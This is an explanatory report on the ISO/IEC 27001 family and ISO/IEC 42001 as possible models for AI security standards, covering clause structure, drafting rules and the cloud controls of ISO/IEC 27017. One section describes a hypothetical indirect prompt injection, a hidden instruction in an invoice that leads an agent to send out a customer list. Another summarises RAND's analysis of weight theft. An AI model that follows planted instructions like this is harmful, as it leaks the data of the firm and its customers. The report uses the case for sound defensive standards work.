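# The ISO 27001 family and ISO/IEC 42001 as a model for modular AI security standards

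## Management-system standards and the two AI security problems

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security in an organisation, and ISO/IEC 42001 is its counterpart for managing artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish them jointly. Their members are national bodies, which send experts to the committees that draft the standards. Following such standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

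ISO and IEC have built a family of documents around ISO/IEC 27001 for particular fields, including cloud services and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001, which they published in 2023, uses the same clause structure. This arrangement is a possible model for AI security standards, which need to address two different problems. One is the theft of the most advanced models from the companies that train them, and the other is the manipulation of the AI products and agents that companies of all kinds now run.

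### What a management-system standard is

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation must run some part of its affairs, including who sets policy, how staff assess and respond to risk, and how managers check the results and correct mistakes. The examples in ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* include standards on quality, food safety, road traffic, bribery and sustainable cocoa. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, describes management-system standards as the most widely adopted standards in the world.

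A product standard sets requirements for an object, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the impact a helmet must withstand, and a tester can measure the object and pass or fail it. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work. The two are easy to confuse, and ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that oversee auditors, issued a joint statement on the point for ISO 9001, the quality standard. They explain that ISO 9001 contains requirements for an organisation's quality management system and none for its products. A factory with an ISO 9001 certificate may still make a faulty part, and the certificate does not mean that its products are better than a competitor's.

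An organisation that conforms to ISO/IEC 27001 has, in the wording of ISO/IEC (2022), "put in place a system to manage risks" to the data it owns or handles. An auditor who confirms this has examined the management system, but has not shown that a given server or AI model would survive a determined attack.

A technical specification describes how a piece of technology must work, such as the exact steps of an encryption algorithm, so that equipment from different makers can interoperate. This section uses the term in that engineering sense. ISO also uses "Technical Specification" as the name of a publication type, separate from its International Standards, which include product standards, test methods and management-system standards. A specification in the engineering sense leaves the implementer little choice. A hospital and a bank, however, can follow the same management-system standard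 and end up with quite different defences, because it leaves many decisions to them.

### Requirements and guidance

ISO divides management-system standards into two types. A Type A standard contains requirements, which the drafters mark with the word "shall", and an organisation can claim to conform to it. A Type B standard contains only recommendations or supporting information. ISO treats a document that mixes requirements with recommendations or supporting information as Type A, because any requirement gives an auditor something to check.

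An organisation can audit itself, or a customer or an independent auditor can audit it. Only an independent audit against a Type A standard can lead to a certificate. The independent auditor is called a certification body, and its accreditation is the national approval that shows it is competent. A certificate's scope is the part of the organisation, the sites and the services that it covers.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a Type A standard. ISO/IEC (2022) describes its requirements as generic and intended for organisations of any type, size or nature, and does not allow organisations to exclude any of the management requirements, which are in Clauses 4 to 10. The current edition, published in October 2022, is 19 pages long.

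Its companion, ISO/IEC 27002, is 152 pages long, and the difference reflects their different roles. ISO/IEC (2022) describes it as "a reference set of generic information security controls" with advice on carrying them out. A control is a measure that changes a risk, such as screening job applicants or encrypting stored data. The 2022 edition has 93 controls, down from 114, according to BSI's *What's new about ISO/IEC 27002:2022?*, and eleven are new, including controls on threat intelligence and the use of cloud services. ISO/IEC 27002 is guidance, so auditors cannot issue certificates against it.

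Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists the controls from ISO/IEC 27002 without the advice on implementing them. An organisation assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and compares its choice with Annex A. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies both including them and leaving out any control in the annex. For example, a firm that owns no data centre might omit some of the controls on physical premises, but would have to explain why. An organisation must therefore meet every management clause but can argue that a particular control is unnecessary. This flexibility causes much of the difficulty with AI, because a standard meant to stop a strong attacker may need to make some measures compulsory.

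### The two committees

ISO and IEC jointly develop information technology standards through a committee called JTC 1, whose subcommittees draft them. SC 27, the subcommittee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, wrote ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, along with standards for encryption and for testing security products. It has 55 participating members, 39 observers, more than 2,000 registered experts and 257 publications, with another 69 in preparation (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The German standards institute, DIN, provides its secretariat.

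SC 42 is much younger. ISO and IEC created it in 2017, with the American National Standards Institute as secretariat. According to ISO, its scope is standardisation in artificial intelligence, including guidance to other committees that develop AI applications. It approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020.

AI security falls within the remit of both SC 27 and SC 42. SC 27's scope covers the protection of information and information technology in general, which includes model files, and SC 42 is meant to be the focus of JTC 1's work on AI. The two committees have tried to coordinate, and in October 2019 SC 42 set up a temporary group to collaborate with SC 27, which it renewed at five plenary meetings between April 2021 and April 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). As of August 2026, SC 27 lists joint working groups for blockchain and for testing biometric products, but none with SC 42.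 Anyone who proposes an AI security standard to ISO will have to settle which committee should own it, and the choice is likely to affect whether the result looks more like a security standard or an AI standard.

### Three ways of adding a domain

ISO/IEC 27001 is deliberately generic, so it offers little guidance on the specifics of any one field. ISO and IEC have addressed this in three ways.

A control add-on supplies extra controls and guidance for one domain and has no management clauses of its own. For example, the new edition of ISO/IEC 27017, the cloud standard, gives both cloud providers and their customers further guidance on existing ISO/IEC 27002 controls, along with controls specific to cloud services (ISO/IEC, 2026).

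A dependent extension adds requirements to ISO/IEC 27001 and cannot be used without it. The 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701, on privacy, took this form, and its title describes it as an extension to ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002 (ISO/IEC, 2019). An organisation that wanted a privacy certificate had to have an information security management system first.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standalone sibling of ISO/IEC 27001. It has a full set of management clauses, which follow the structure the two standards share, and an organisation can be certified to it alone. ISO offers it to any entity that develops, provides or uses AI-based products or services. Davies (2024), in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, notes that privacy professionals who know ISO/IEC 27001 will recognise its clauses and terms.

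A domain can also move from one form to another. ISO and IEC released a new edition of ISO/IEC 27701 on 14 October 2025. According to *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*, a notice from the large certification body DNV, the main change is that the standard no longer depends on ISO/IEC 27001. The contents list in ISO/IEC (2025) supports this, as it has a complete set of clauses from the context of the organisation to continual improvement.

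### A state service and a developer's weights

A foreign intelligence service might try to copy the weights of one of the world's most capable AI models. The weights are the very large set of numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The company that trained the model keeps them on servers that must stay online because customers use the model over the internet all day. The intelligence service might recruit an engineer, or break into a software supplier and work inwards from there, then move the files out slowly enough to escape notice.

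The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied this problem in detail and explains why a thief would want the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense, along with the work of gathering data and improving algorithms. RAND estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but that is harder for a company to keep secret, and an expert might infer it from the weights. After the theft, the new holder can use the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring, and the company cannot recall the copy.

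Frontier model files take up terabytes, so a copy in transit is easier to spot than a stolen password or a design an engineer has memorized.

Only those who hold such weights can protect them, so RAND directs its recommendations to AI organisations. It leaves out models whose weights the developer has already published, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. That leaves a handful of companies. RAND argues that the stakes go beyond these companies' commercial interests because future models may have capabilities that matter to national security. It concludes that standards matter here too, because when the consequences reach the public, one security team's private view of the threat is not enough, and policymakers need a shared understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security.

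RAND's assessment of the risk of such a theft rests on the literature and on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them on the staff of frontier AI companies, and draws much of its evidence from attacks on other kinds of digital system. RAND counts one known leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second. The press reported both, which involved models from Meta and the French company Mistral, as leaks and not as espionage. The case for preparing against states is thus a judgement about what capable attackers could and would want to do. RAND grades the necessary defences in five security levels according to the attacker.

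### A planted instruction and a company's agent

A wholesale firm that has never trained a model might rent one from a developer and build an AI agent on it to process suppliers' invoices. An AI agent is software in which a model reads incoming material and acts through tools, in this case the firm's email and customer database. An attacker could send an invoice with an instruction, in white type on a white page, to attach the customer list to the reply.

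The attacker does not have to break into anything, because the model receives the firm's instructions and the invoice text as a single stream of words, and no known technique separates the two with complete reliability. If the attack works, the agent looks up the customer list and sends it out under the firm's credentials. A monitoring system that watches for intruders would record an authorised account doing things it has permission to do. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in material the agent reads, not from the person who operates it.

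The wholesaler never had the model weights, which stayed where they were. Protection against weight theft is therefore separate from AI application security, which protects deployed AI products and agents against manipulation, data leaks and misuse of their tools, and either can fail without the other. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity and preventing misuse of legitimate interfaces are important, but did not cover them.

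The developer that rents out the model can train it to resist planted instructions but does not know what the wholesaler has connected it to. The wholesaler decides what the agent may read, which tools it may use, and which actions need a person's approval. Every other organisation that deploys an agent makes the same decisions, and there are very many of these deployers, from banks and public agencies to firms with a dozen employees and no security staff. A single incident usually harms one firm and its customers, through lost data, false payments or broken contracts. The total harm may still be large, because an attacker can send the same invoice to thousands of firms.

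### One standard or two

A single AI security standard may not suit both cases. The wholesaler has no weights to guard, and most measures against a foreign intelligence service would be beyond its means. The developer faces both problems because it also runs agents. If one of those agents reads outside documents and can reach the servers that store the weights, the attacker in the second case could use it to get to them.

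Protection of frontier weights and AI application security could share one standard or have separate standards on a common base. With one standard, a developer and a wholesaler would use the same document, and each would apply the parts that fit. With separate standards, each problem would have its own controls, and both standards would rely on a core that organisations already know, most obviously ISO/IEC 27001 and its management clauses. A company with both problems could then adopt both standards and run them as one system. Each standard could be a control add-on, a dependent extension or a standalone sibling, and the two need not take the same form.

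## The clause structure that ISO management standards share

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 share a template that ISO calls the Harmonized Structure. It consists of clause numbers and titles, core text and definitions, and committees must use it in every certifiable management-system standard. The core text has the placeholder "XXX" where the name of the field belongs. SC 27, the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 27001, replaces it with "information security". SC 42, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001, replaces it with "AI". Each committee also adds its own requirements.

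ISO introduced the template in 2012. Until then, each committee arranged its standard in its own way, so the same requirement appeared in different places. Internal audit was Clause 8.2.2 in the 2008 edition of ISO 9001, Clause 4.5.5 in the 2004 edition of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, and Clause 6 in the 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. A company with all three certificates had to reconcile three texts that required much the same work. Internal audit is now Clause 9.2 in all three. ISO/IEC 27001 adopted the shared text in its 2013 edition. Older guides call the template the "High Level Structure", ISO's earlier name for it.

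### What Clauses 4 to 10 require

The first three clauses contain the scope, references and definitions. The requirements begin with Clause 4, and the wholesaler with the invoice agent can illustrate them.

Under Clause 4, on context, the organisation works out which external and internal issues affect its management system, who has an interest in it, and which of those parties' requirements it will meet. For the wholesaler, the interested parties would include its customers, the data protection regulator and the developer that rents it the model. The organisation then sets the boundary of the system, which may be a single department. The core definitions allow for this because "organization" means only the part inside the boundary, and "top management" means the people who run that part. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), where MSS stands for management-system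 standards, warns drafters not to confuse the scope of the standard, the scope of the organisation's system and the scope of any certificate.

Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to issue a policy, provide resources, build the requirements into the ordinary running of the business and assign responsibilities. The wholesaler's directors could delegate the daily work to an IT manager but would still be accountable for the system.

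Clause 6 covers planning. The organisation identifies risks and opportunities, decides what to do about them, and sets objectives, which should be measurable where practicable. For each objective, it plans who will do what, with which resources and by when. It must also plan changes to the management system, so that a reorganisation does not leave a task without an owner.

Clause 7 covers support, meaning the resources, skills and records that the rest of the management system depends on. People whose work affects the system must be competent and know the policy. The organisation must decide what to communicate and to whom, and keep its documents current and protected.

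The core text of Clause 8, on operation, is short. It requires the organisation to carry out what it planned, control the processes involved and keep evidence that it did so. The organisation must also control relevant processes, products and services from outside suppliers, so the wholesaler could not ignore the agent just because another company trained the model. Committees often put much of their own material in this clause.

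Clause 9 covers performance evaluation. The organisation decides what to monitor and measure, audits itself at planned intervals, and has top management review the results. Clause 10 covers improvement. When something fails to meet a requirement, the organisation must correct it, look for the cause, check whether the same problem exists elsewhere, and review whether the fix worked.

Two drafting choices affect how much the shared clauses demand. First, the core text defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. An organisation is therefore judged against its own plan, and a modest plan is easier to fulfil than an ambitious one. Second, many requirements use the verb "determine", which ISO tells drafters does not by itself oblige an organisation to keep a written record. Drafters who want evidence for an auditor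 have to write that the information must be available as evidence.

### Audit and risk in the two standards

Clause 9.2, on internal audit, is almost the same in ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Both require an audit programme that considers the importance of each process and the results of earlier audits, auditors chosen to ensure impartiality, and reports to the relevant managers. A company using both standards could run one audit programme and change only the questions.

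Clause 6.1, on risk, starts from the same core text. The organisation must identify risks and opportunities that could stop its management system from achieving its intended results or cause unwanted effects, plan actions, and evaluate whether the actions worked. The core text does not prescribe a method for assessing risk. SC 27 added one to ISO/IEC 27001 in Clauses 6.1.2 (assessment) and 6.1.3 (treatment), and SC 42 used the same clause numbers and much of the same wording in ISO/IEC 42001.

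| Step in Clause 6.1 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the method | Repeated assessments give consistent, valid and comparable results | The same |
| Risks to identify | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information | Whatever helps or hinders the organisation's AI objectives |
| Consequences to assess | Those that would follow if the risk materialised | The same, for the organisation, individuals and societies |
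| Choice of controls | Compare with the standard's own Annex A | Compare with a different Annex A, on AI |
| Approval of remaining risk | Risk owners | Designated management |
| Further assessment | None | Impact of AI systems on people and societies (6.1.4) |

The differences follow from what each field protects. If a planted instruction made the wholesaler's agent send out the customer list, an assessment under ISO/IEC 27001 would record a loss of confidentiality. If the agent kept delaying payments to small suppliers because of a pattern in its training data, an information security assessment could easily miss the problem, since no information would have leaked. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the wholesaler would have to consider the effect on the suppliers and, under Clause 6.1.4, foreseeable misuse of the agent. Each standard makes matching additions to Clause 8, which require the organisation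 to repeat these assessments as circumstances change.

The two standards thus share more than the template. Annex SL does not oblige one committee to copy another's additions, but ISO advises drafters to look for similar additions in other management standards and, where they can, to use the same or similar text in the same place. For anyone designing an AI security standard, the steps that SC 27 and SC 42 already share are as useful a starting point as the compulsory core.

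The two standards differ in their vocabulary as well as in their added clauses. ISO/IEC 42001 defines its core terms in Clause 3, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 relies on a separate vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 27000. The 2018 edition of that vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while ISO/IEC 42001 uses the template's shorter "effect of uncertainty". Under both definitions the effect may be good or bad, which surprises many security staff, who use "risk" only for harm.

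### What a committee may add or change

For years, the rules for using the template were in Annex SL of the ISO supplement to the ISO/IEC Directives, the procedures that committees follow. Most commentary still describes the version in ISO (2021). A requirements standard must apply the whole structure. Guidance on how to implement such a standard must follow its clause sequence down to the two-digit level, such as 10.2. Committees writing other kinds of guidance may choose a different arrangement.

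A committee may add bullet points, notes, paragraphs and whole subclauses to the shared text. While drafting, it prints the shared text in blue and its own in black, so that national bodies can tell them apart when they comment and vote. The main limit is that field-specific text may not "contradict or undermine the intent of the harmonized structure". SC 42 could therefore add an impact assessment to the planning clause, but it could not remove the requirement for top management to review the system.

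Annex SL also allows a committee to amend the shared text if exceptional circumstances in its field make part of it impossible to apply. ISO calls such an amendment a deviation. The committee must justify it in a deviation report, submitting one version with the draft for public enquiry and a final version with the text for publication. The Joint Technical Coordination Group, which brings together the leaders of the committees that write management standards, keeps the reports and checks them for trends when it revises the template. Difficulties that are not specific to one field go to this group, because they probably affect other standards as well.

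The equivalent rules for SC 27 and SC 42 were in a supplement for JTC 1. The last edition of that supplement, ISO/IEC (2024), repeated Annex SL as Annex JG with few changes, so security and AI standards were under the same rules as quality and environmental standards. One change let committees alter the definition of risk without the justification required for altering other core definitions.

A single edition of the Directives for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, which ISO (2026) announced in a circular letter to its committees, replaced these supplements on 5 October 2026. The procedures for management standards are in its Annex Q, and the drafting rules have moved to Part 2 of the Directives. ISO describes this as a reorganisation that does not alter how committees develop management standards.

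The new wording is more explicit about deviations. ISO/IEC (2026) state that adding field-specific content does not count as a deviation. They allow the Joint Technical Coordination Group and ISO's editors to advise on a deviation but not to reject it. The committee must consider the advice, respond to comments and reach consensus on each deviation among its own members, but it makes the final decision. The standards stay alike mostly because a committee that deviates has to write a justification that other committees will read. A committee that drafted an AI security standard would have more freedom than the word "identical" suggests, though each deviation would make the result harder to combine with ISO/IEC 27001.

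### How the shared text changes

The template itself can change, as it did most recently to address climate change. In September 2021 ISO's members signed the London Declaration, a commitment to use standards against climate change. ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees its committees, saw management standards as a way to act on this commitment because so many businesses already use them. It had the Joint Technical Coordination Group propose additions to the template.

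Clause 4.1 gained a sentence requiring the organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and Clause 4.2 gained a note that interested parties can have requirements related to climate change. Although these additions were small, ISO put them to a ballot of all its members from 24 March to 16 June 2023, using the same approval process as for an International Standard. It reasoned that a change to the template affects every management standard and needs the same legitimacy.

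In February 2024 the IAF and ISO issued a joint communiqué about the climate additions, and ISO amended a batch of published standards, including ISO/IEC 27001. A data centre operator might decide that floods and heatwaves threaten the availability of its servers, while a small software firm might reasonably conclude that climate change is not relevant to its information security. Both meet the requirement if they have considered the question.

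The episode shows how general the template's text has to be. One ballot reached organisations in every field that ISO's management standards cover, but only with a sentence that could apply to all of them. Requirements on AI agents or model files would have to go into the field-specific layer, because a cocoa cooperative must also follow the shared text.

### Getting permission to write a new standard

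Under Annex SL, a committee proposing a new management standard first had to write a justification study. The Technical Management Board or its task force had to approve the study before national bodies voted on the project. If a committee held the vote before this approval, the project went on hold until the board decided. A published standard without a study needed one at its next revision.

ISO listed 30 questions for the study. Ten of them are about market relevance, including who is affected, who opposes the proposal, and what it would cost small, medium and large organisations. Others are about whether an existing committee could take responsibility and whether the new standard would add to the proliferation of management standards. The questions are based on eight general criteria:

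1. Market relevance: the standard meets a need of its main users and of others it affects.
2. Compatibility: it fits with other management standards and with those in its own family.
3. Topic coverage: a generic standard covers enough ground to remove or minimise the need for sector versions.
4. Flexibility: organisations of every size, sector and culture can use it, and can go beyond it to compete.
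5. Free trade: it permits free trade in goods and services, in line with World Trade Organization principles.
6. Applicability of conformity assessment: the proposer has examined whether the market needs self-assessment, customer audits or independent audits, and the standard makes combined audits easier.
7. Exclusions: it contains no specifications, test methods or performance levels for the organisation's products or services.
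8. Ease of use: users can understand, translate and implement it easily, alone or with other management standards.

The 2024 JTC 1 supplement added climate impact, bringing the number of criteria to nine. The current Annex Q has seven. It keeps climate impact but leaves market relevance and free trade off the numbered list, since committees have to consider both for any standard.

The Joint Technical Coordination Group now evaluates the justification, and a joint ISO/IEC task force on management standards decides on it, still before the vote. According to ISO, the vote normally lasts 12 weeks but can be shortened to eight, and the project then has 36 months to reach approval. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001 took about three years from project approval to publication, so a similar project today would have little room for delay.

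A committee can write guidance on a particular requirements standard without a new justification if ISO has already approved one for that standard. The example in both the old and the new rules is ISO/IEC 27003, the guide to implementing ISO/IEC 27001. AI security guidance tied to ISO/IEC 27001 could use this exemption, whereas a new certifiable standard would need the full procedure.

### Sector versions

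The criterion on topic coverage exists because sector-specific versions of a standard multiply easily. Car makers, aerospace companies and medical device makers each have their own quality standard derived from or related to ISO 9001. A supplier to all three industries may need several certificates for one set of factory procedures. ISO therefore expects a generic standard to be broad enough that few industries need their own version, and expects proposers to explain how they have limited such variants.

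The criterion uses the word "should", so sector versions remain possible under conditions. The JTC 1 supplement required their drafters to refer to the generic standard or reproduce its clauses word for word, with the borrowed text clearly marked, and did not allow them to interpret, change or subtract from its requirements. In the 2026 edition, ISO/IEC require a sector standard to build on the generic one without altering, duplicating or contradicting it. The sector committee must also show clear market relevance and set up a liaison with the committee responsible for the generic standard.

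The rules distinguish a sector, which is a part of the economy such as rail or health care, from a discipline, which is a subject that management can address in any sector, such as energy, quality or records. ISO/IEC 42001 treats AI as a discipline, since a hospital and a bank can both use it. An AI security standard could be either. If it were written for the few companies that train frontier models, it would look like a sector version of ISO/IEC 27001, and its drafters would have to leave that standard's requirements intact. A standard for anyone who deploys an AI agent would look more like a discipline, which would raise the question of why ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 do not already cover it.

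### No product specifications or performance levels

The exclusions criterion is the only one of the eight that uses the binding word "shall", and the 2026 edition kept its wording. It prohibits a management standard from including specifications, test methods or performance levels (which ISO explains as the setting of limits) for products or services that the organisation provides. The rule follows the distinction between system and product in the joint statement on ISO 9001.

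SC 42 could use ISO/IEC 42001 to require a developer to decide how it will test its models and to act on the results, but it could not set a maximum error rate for a chatbot or a minimum share of planted instructions that an agent must resist. A certified developer can therefore sell a model that readily follows planted instructions, provided the developer assessed that risk and accepted it under its own criteria.

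The ban covers only what an organisation provides to others. It does not cover measures that an organisation applies to its own buildings, networks and files, which largely make up the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. Model weights are harder to classify because a developer guards the files internally but sells access to what they produce. On a plain reading, the ban allows a requirement on how staff reach the files, because this concerns the developer's own security. A limit on how much a customer can extract through the paid interface looks more like a performance level for a service.

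Committees that want to set limits and test methods for products publish them in separate standards. SC 27, for example, publishes ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, which laboratories use to evaluate security products such as smart cards and firewalls.

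## Adding controls to ISO/IEC 27001: the cloud standard

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has no control specifically for keeping one cloud customer's data separate from another's on a shared server. A company that rents out such servers needs one, and clause 6.1.3 of the standard, on risk treatment, allows it to write its own or take one from another document. ISO/IEC 27017, the cloud standard, supplies controls of this kind. Every control add-on to ISO/IEC 27001 relies on clause 6.1.3.

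### How Clause 6.1.3 works

Clause 6.1.3 starts from the results of the risk assessment in Clause 6.1.2. By then the organisation has set criteria for the risks it will accept, identified the risks to its information, and named an owner for each. It has also estimated the likelihood and consequences of each risk and decided which to deal with first. Treatment then takes six steps:

1. Choose an option for each risk. The organisation can reduce the risk with controls, avoid it by giving up the activity, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it.
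2. Determine all the controls that the chosen options need.
3. Compare those controls with the 93 in Annex A, to check that nothing necessary is missing.
4. Write the Statement of Applicability, which must also record whether each necessary control is in place.
5. Draw up a plan for treating the risks.
6. Have the risk owners approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

An organisation that follows this order lists its own controls before it opens Annex A, then uses the annex to check for omissions. A note to the second step allows the organisation to design controls itself or take them from any source, so a bank's engineering rules, a government catalogue and ISO/IEC 27017 are equally acceptable.

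The check in the third step can reveal only overlooked controls that are in Annex A. It will show that a cloud provider has overlooked backups, but not that it has overlooked the separation of its customers, for which Annex A has no control. The fourth step has the same limit, since the organisation must justify leaving out an Annex A control but not a control from any other document. An AI security standard in the form of a control add-on would have this weakness too. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a developer could adopt the add-on's controls but would not have to explain leaving them out.

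ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27017* notes that neither the cloud standard nor ISO/IEC 27002 covers options for treating risk other than controls in much depth, and calls this a bias throughout the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The page is part of a website about the family run by the company IsecT. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 gives the options equal standing, but an organisation that turns to the guidance will find a great deal about controls and little about when to avoid or share a risk.

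### Advice in two columns

The second edition of the cloud standard is dated 27 July 2026. Its clauses follow those of ISO/IEC 27002, which divides its 93 controls into 37 organisational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological ones. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, goes through all of them in order. Where cloud computing changes nothing, the draft refers the reader to ISO/IEC 27002. Otherwise it adds a passage headed "guidance for cloud services". The 14 physical controls take up little more than a page, presumably because cloud providers need much the same physical security as other organisations.

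The added guidance is in tables with one column for the cloud customer and one for the provider. If both need the same advice, a single entry covers both columns. Under control 5.1, on security policies, the customer should write a policy on its use of cloud services, taking into account, among other things, whether the provider's staff can reach its information, which of its own administrators have special privileges, and in which countries the provider may store its data. The provider should set rules on isolating customers from one another, on its own staff's access to customer data, and on how it will tell customers about changes and breaches.

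In the 2025 draft of this control, the purpose of the provider's rules was to support the provider's own security policy. The final draft of 2026 changed that purpose to supporting the customer's security.

The general clauses divide the work in the same way. Before signing up, the customer should compare its security needs with what the service offers. Afterwards, the customer should manage its use of the service to keep meeting those needs, and the provider should supply the necessary information and technical support. If the provider's controls are fixed, the customer may have to add some of its own. Much of the provider's share therefore consists of telling customers, through contracts and other documents, what they cannot find out for themselves.

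The cloud standard also has four controls that ISO/IEC 27002 lacks.

| Control | Title | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 5.38 | Shared roles and responsibilities within a cloud computing environment | Settles which security tasks fall to the customer and which to the provider |
| 5.39 | Agreement on the roles and responsibilities of the cloud service partner | Settles the tasks of a partner in the arrangement |
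| 8.35 | Segregation in virtual computing environments | Isolates customers from one another, and the provider's own systems from its customers |
| 8.36 | Detection and prevention of unauthorized use of cloud services | Deals, for example, with staff who sign up for a service their employer has not approved |

Control 5.38 matters most for the division of duties. An organisation can meet every item in its own column and still suffer a breach if the customer and the provider each believe the other is responsible for a task, such as keeping the activity logs. They can prevent this by agreeing on the division and writing it down.

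### The objection that there are more than two parties

ISO27001security criticises the cloud standard for an "unrealistically simplistic view" that treats each relationship as one customer dealing with one provider. It argues that, in practice, several suppliers often deliver a service to many clients. One supplier may run the data centre, another the virtual servers, and others the databases and applications, and the arrangement usually changes before long. Each relationship adds its own risks, such as dependence on a subcontractor the customer has never heard of.

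The final draft partly addresses arrangements with more than two parties. It describes a supply chain in which one provider offers computing infrastructure and a second sells an application that runs on it. The second provider is both a customer and a provider, and ISO/IEC tell such an organisation to consider which controls apply to it in each role. They also describe arrangements in which a customer coordinates several providers, one provider combines the services of others, or several providers pool their resources.

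Control 5.39 introduces another party, the cloud service partner. In ISO's cloud vocabulary, a partner supports the activities of the customer or the provider, as a broker or an auditor does. ISO27001security takes "partner" to mean both the customer and the provider, but the final draft's list of abbreviations has separate entries for customer, provider and partner, so the partner seems more likely to be a third party.

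The objection is stronger against the guidance tables, which have two columns however many companies are involved. A company in the middle of a chain has to read both columns and work out for itself how its obligations to its customers depend on its suppliers' promises. AI agents would raise the same difficulty. The wholesaler's invoice agent involves the model's developer, the email tool's supplier, the wholesaler itself and perhaps a separate cloud host, and a two-column table would not show which of them should stop a planted instruction.

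### Control 8.35 from risk to audit

A small firm that sells payroll software over the internet can illustrate how a borrowed control works. It rents computers from a large cloud provider and runs a separate copy of its software for each of 300 employers on those shared machines. The firm is therefore both a cloud customer and a cloud provider.

During its risk assessment, the firm notes that a software flaw or a configuration mistake could let someone at one employer read the salaries of another employer's staff, which would be a loss of confidentiality. The firm makes its head of engineering the risk owner, judges the event unlikely but very damaging, and finds the risk greater than it is prepared to accept.

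The firm could then accept the risk, buy insurance, or stop sharing machines between employers, which would be expensive. It decides to reduce the risk with controls, looks for suitable ones, and adopts control 8.35 together with some Annex A controls on networks and access.

When the firm compares its list with Annex A, it finds no counterpart to 8.35. The nearest is 8.22, on separating networks, which would not stop a leak between two copies of the software on the same machine. The firm keeps both and records them in its Statement of Applicability, part of which might look like this:

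| Control | Source | Necessary | Reason | In place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.23 Information security for use of cloud services | Annex A | Yes | The firm rents its computers from a cloud provider | Yes |
| 8.22 Segregation of networks | Annex A | Yes | Staff and customer systems share a physical network | Yes |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | Annex A | No | The firm's own staff write all its software | – |
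| 8.35 Segregation in virtual computing environments | ISO/IEC 27017 | Yes | Employers' salary data sit on shared machines | Planned for March |

The treatment plan sets out who will do the work on control 8.35 and by when. The head of engineering approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk, since separation on a shared machine can never be perfect. Under control 5.38, the firm must also define where its responsibility ends. The cloud provider keeps the firm's machines apart from those of its other clients, and the firm keeps the employers apart within its own machines.

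An auditor can follow the same path, for example by choosing 8.35 from the Statement of Applicability, asking which risk it addresses, and then asking for evidence that it works. The evidence could include the settings of the software that separates the copies, records of security updates, and the results of a test in which an engineer logged in as one employer and tried to open another employer's files.

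If the firm has not done the work by April, the auditor can report a failure to meet ISO/IEC 27001, because Clause 8 requires the firm to carry out its treatment plan. The firm took on this obligation when it declared the control necessary. If it had not listed 8.35, the auditor could still ask why a payroll company with shared machines had not identified the risk of a leak between customers. The finding would then concern the risk assessment, because ISO/IEC 27017 contains no requirement that the firm could have broken.

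The firm also has some freedom in how it carries out the control. The guidance uses "should", so an auditor has no grounds for a finding merely because the firm separated its customers by a method that ISO/IEC 27017 does not mention. The auditor assesses whether the method deals with the risk.

An employer might list 8.35 in its own Statement of Applicability, but it cannot carry out the control or see inside the payroll firm's machines. The 2015 edition, reprinted in the International Telecommunication Union's *Cloud computing*, advises the provider to help the customer verify the separation of networks where appropriate. A developer that rents out an AI model is in a similar position to the payroll firm, because many companies' documents pass through its servers and those companies cannot check how it keeps the documents separate.

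According to ISO27001security, ISO has no plans for a requirements standard specifically for certifying the security of cloud providers. Providers can obtain certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and other requirements standards, or use schemes outside ISO, such as the STAR programme of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The 2025 draft of the cloud standard excluded "any and all aspects of conformity assessment" from its scope. The final draft dropped that wording but was still a guidance document.

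### The 2015 edition

ISO, IEC and the ITU developed the first edition together, and the ITU published the identical text as its Recommendation X.1631. That edition had seven controls of its own in a separate annex, and each had the prefix CLD, for "cloud". They covered:

- shared roles and responsibilities (CLD.6.3.1)
- removal of a customer's assets when the service ends (CLD.8.1.5)
- segregation in virtual computing environments (CLD.9.5.1)
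- hardening of virtual machines (CLD.9.5.2)
- the work of administrators (CLD.12.1.5)
- monitoring of cloud services (CLD.12.4.5)
- consistent security for virtual and physical networks (CLD.13.1.4)

Control 8.35 has the same title as CLD.9.5.1. According to ITU, the older control's objective was to reduce the risks of using a shared virtual environment. *Segregation of customer’s virtual environments in relation to offered cloud services*, a page from the compliance software vendor Cyberday, paraphrases CLD.9.5.1. The provider should separate customers' data, applications, operating systems, storage and networks, and keep its own administrative systems apart from the resources that customers use.

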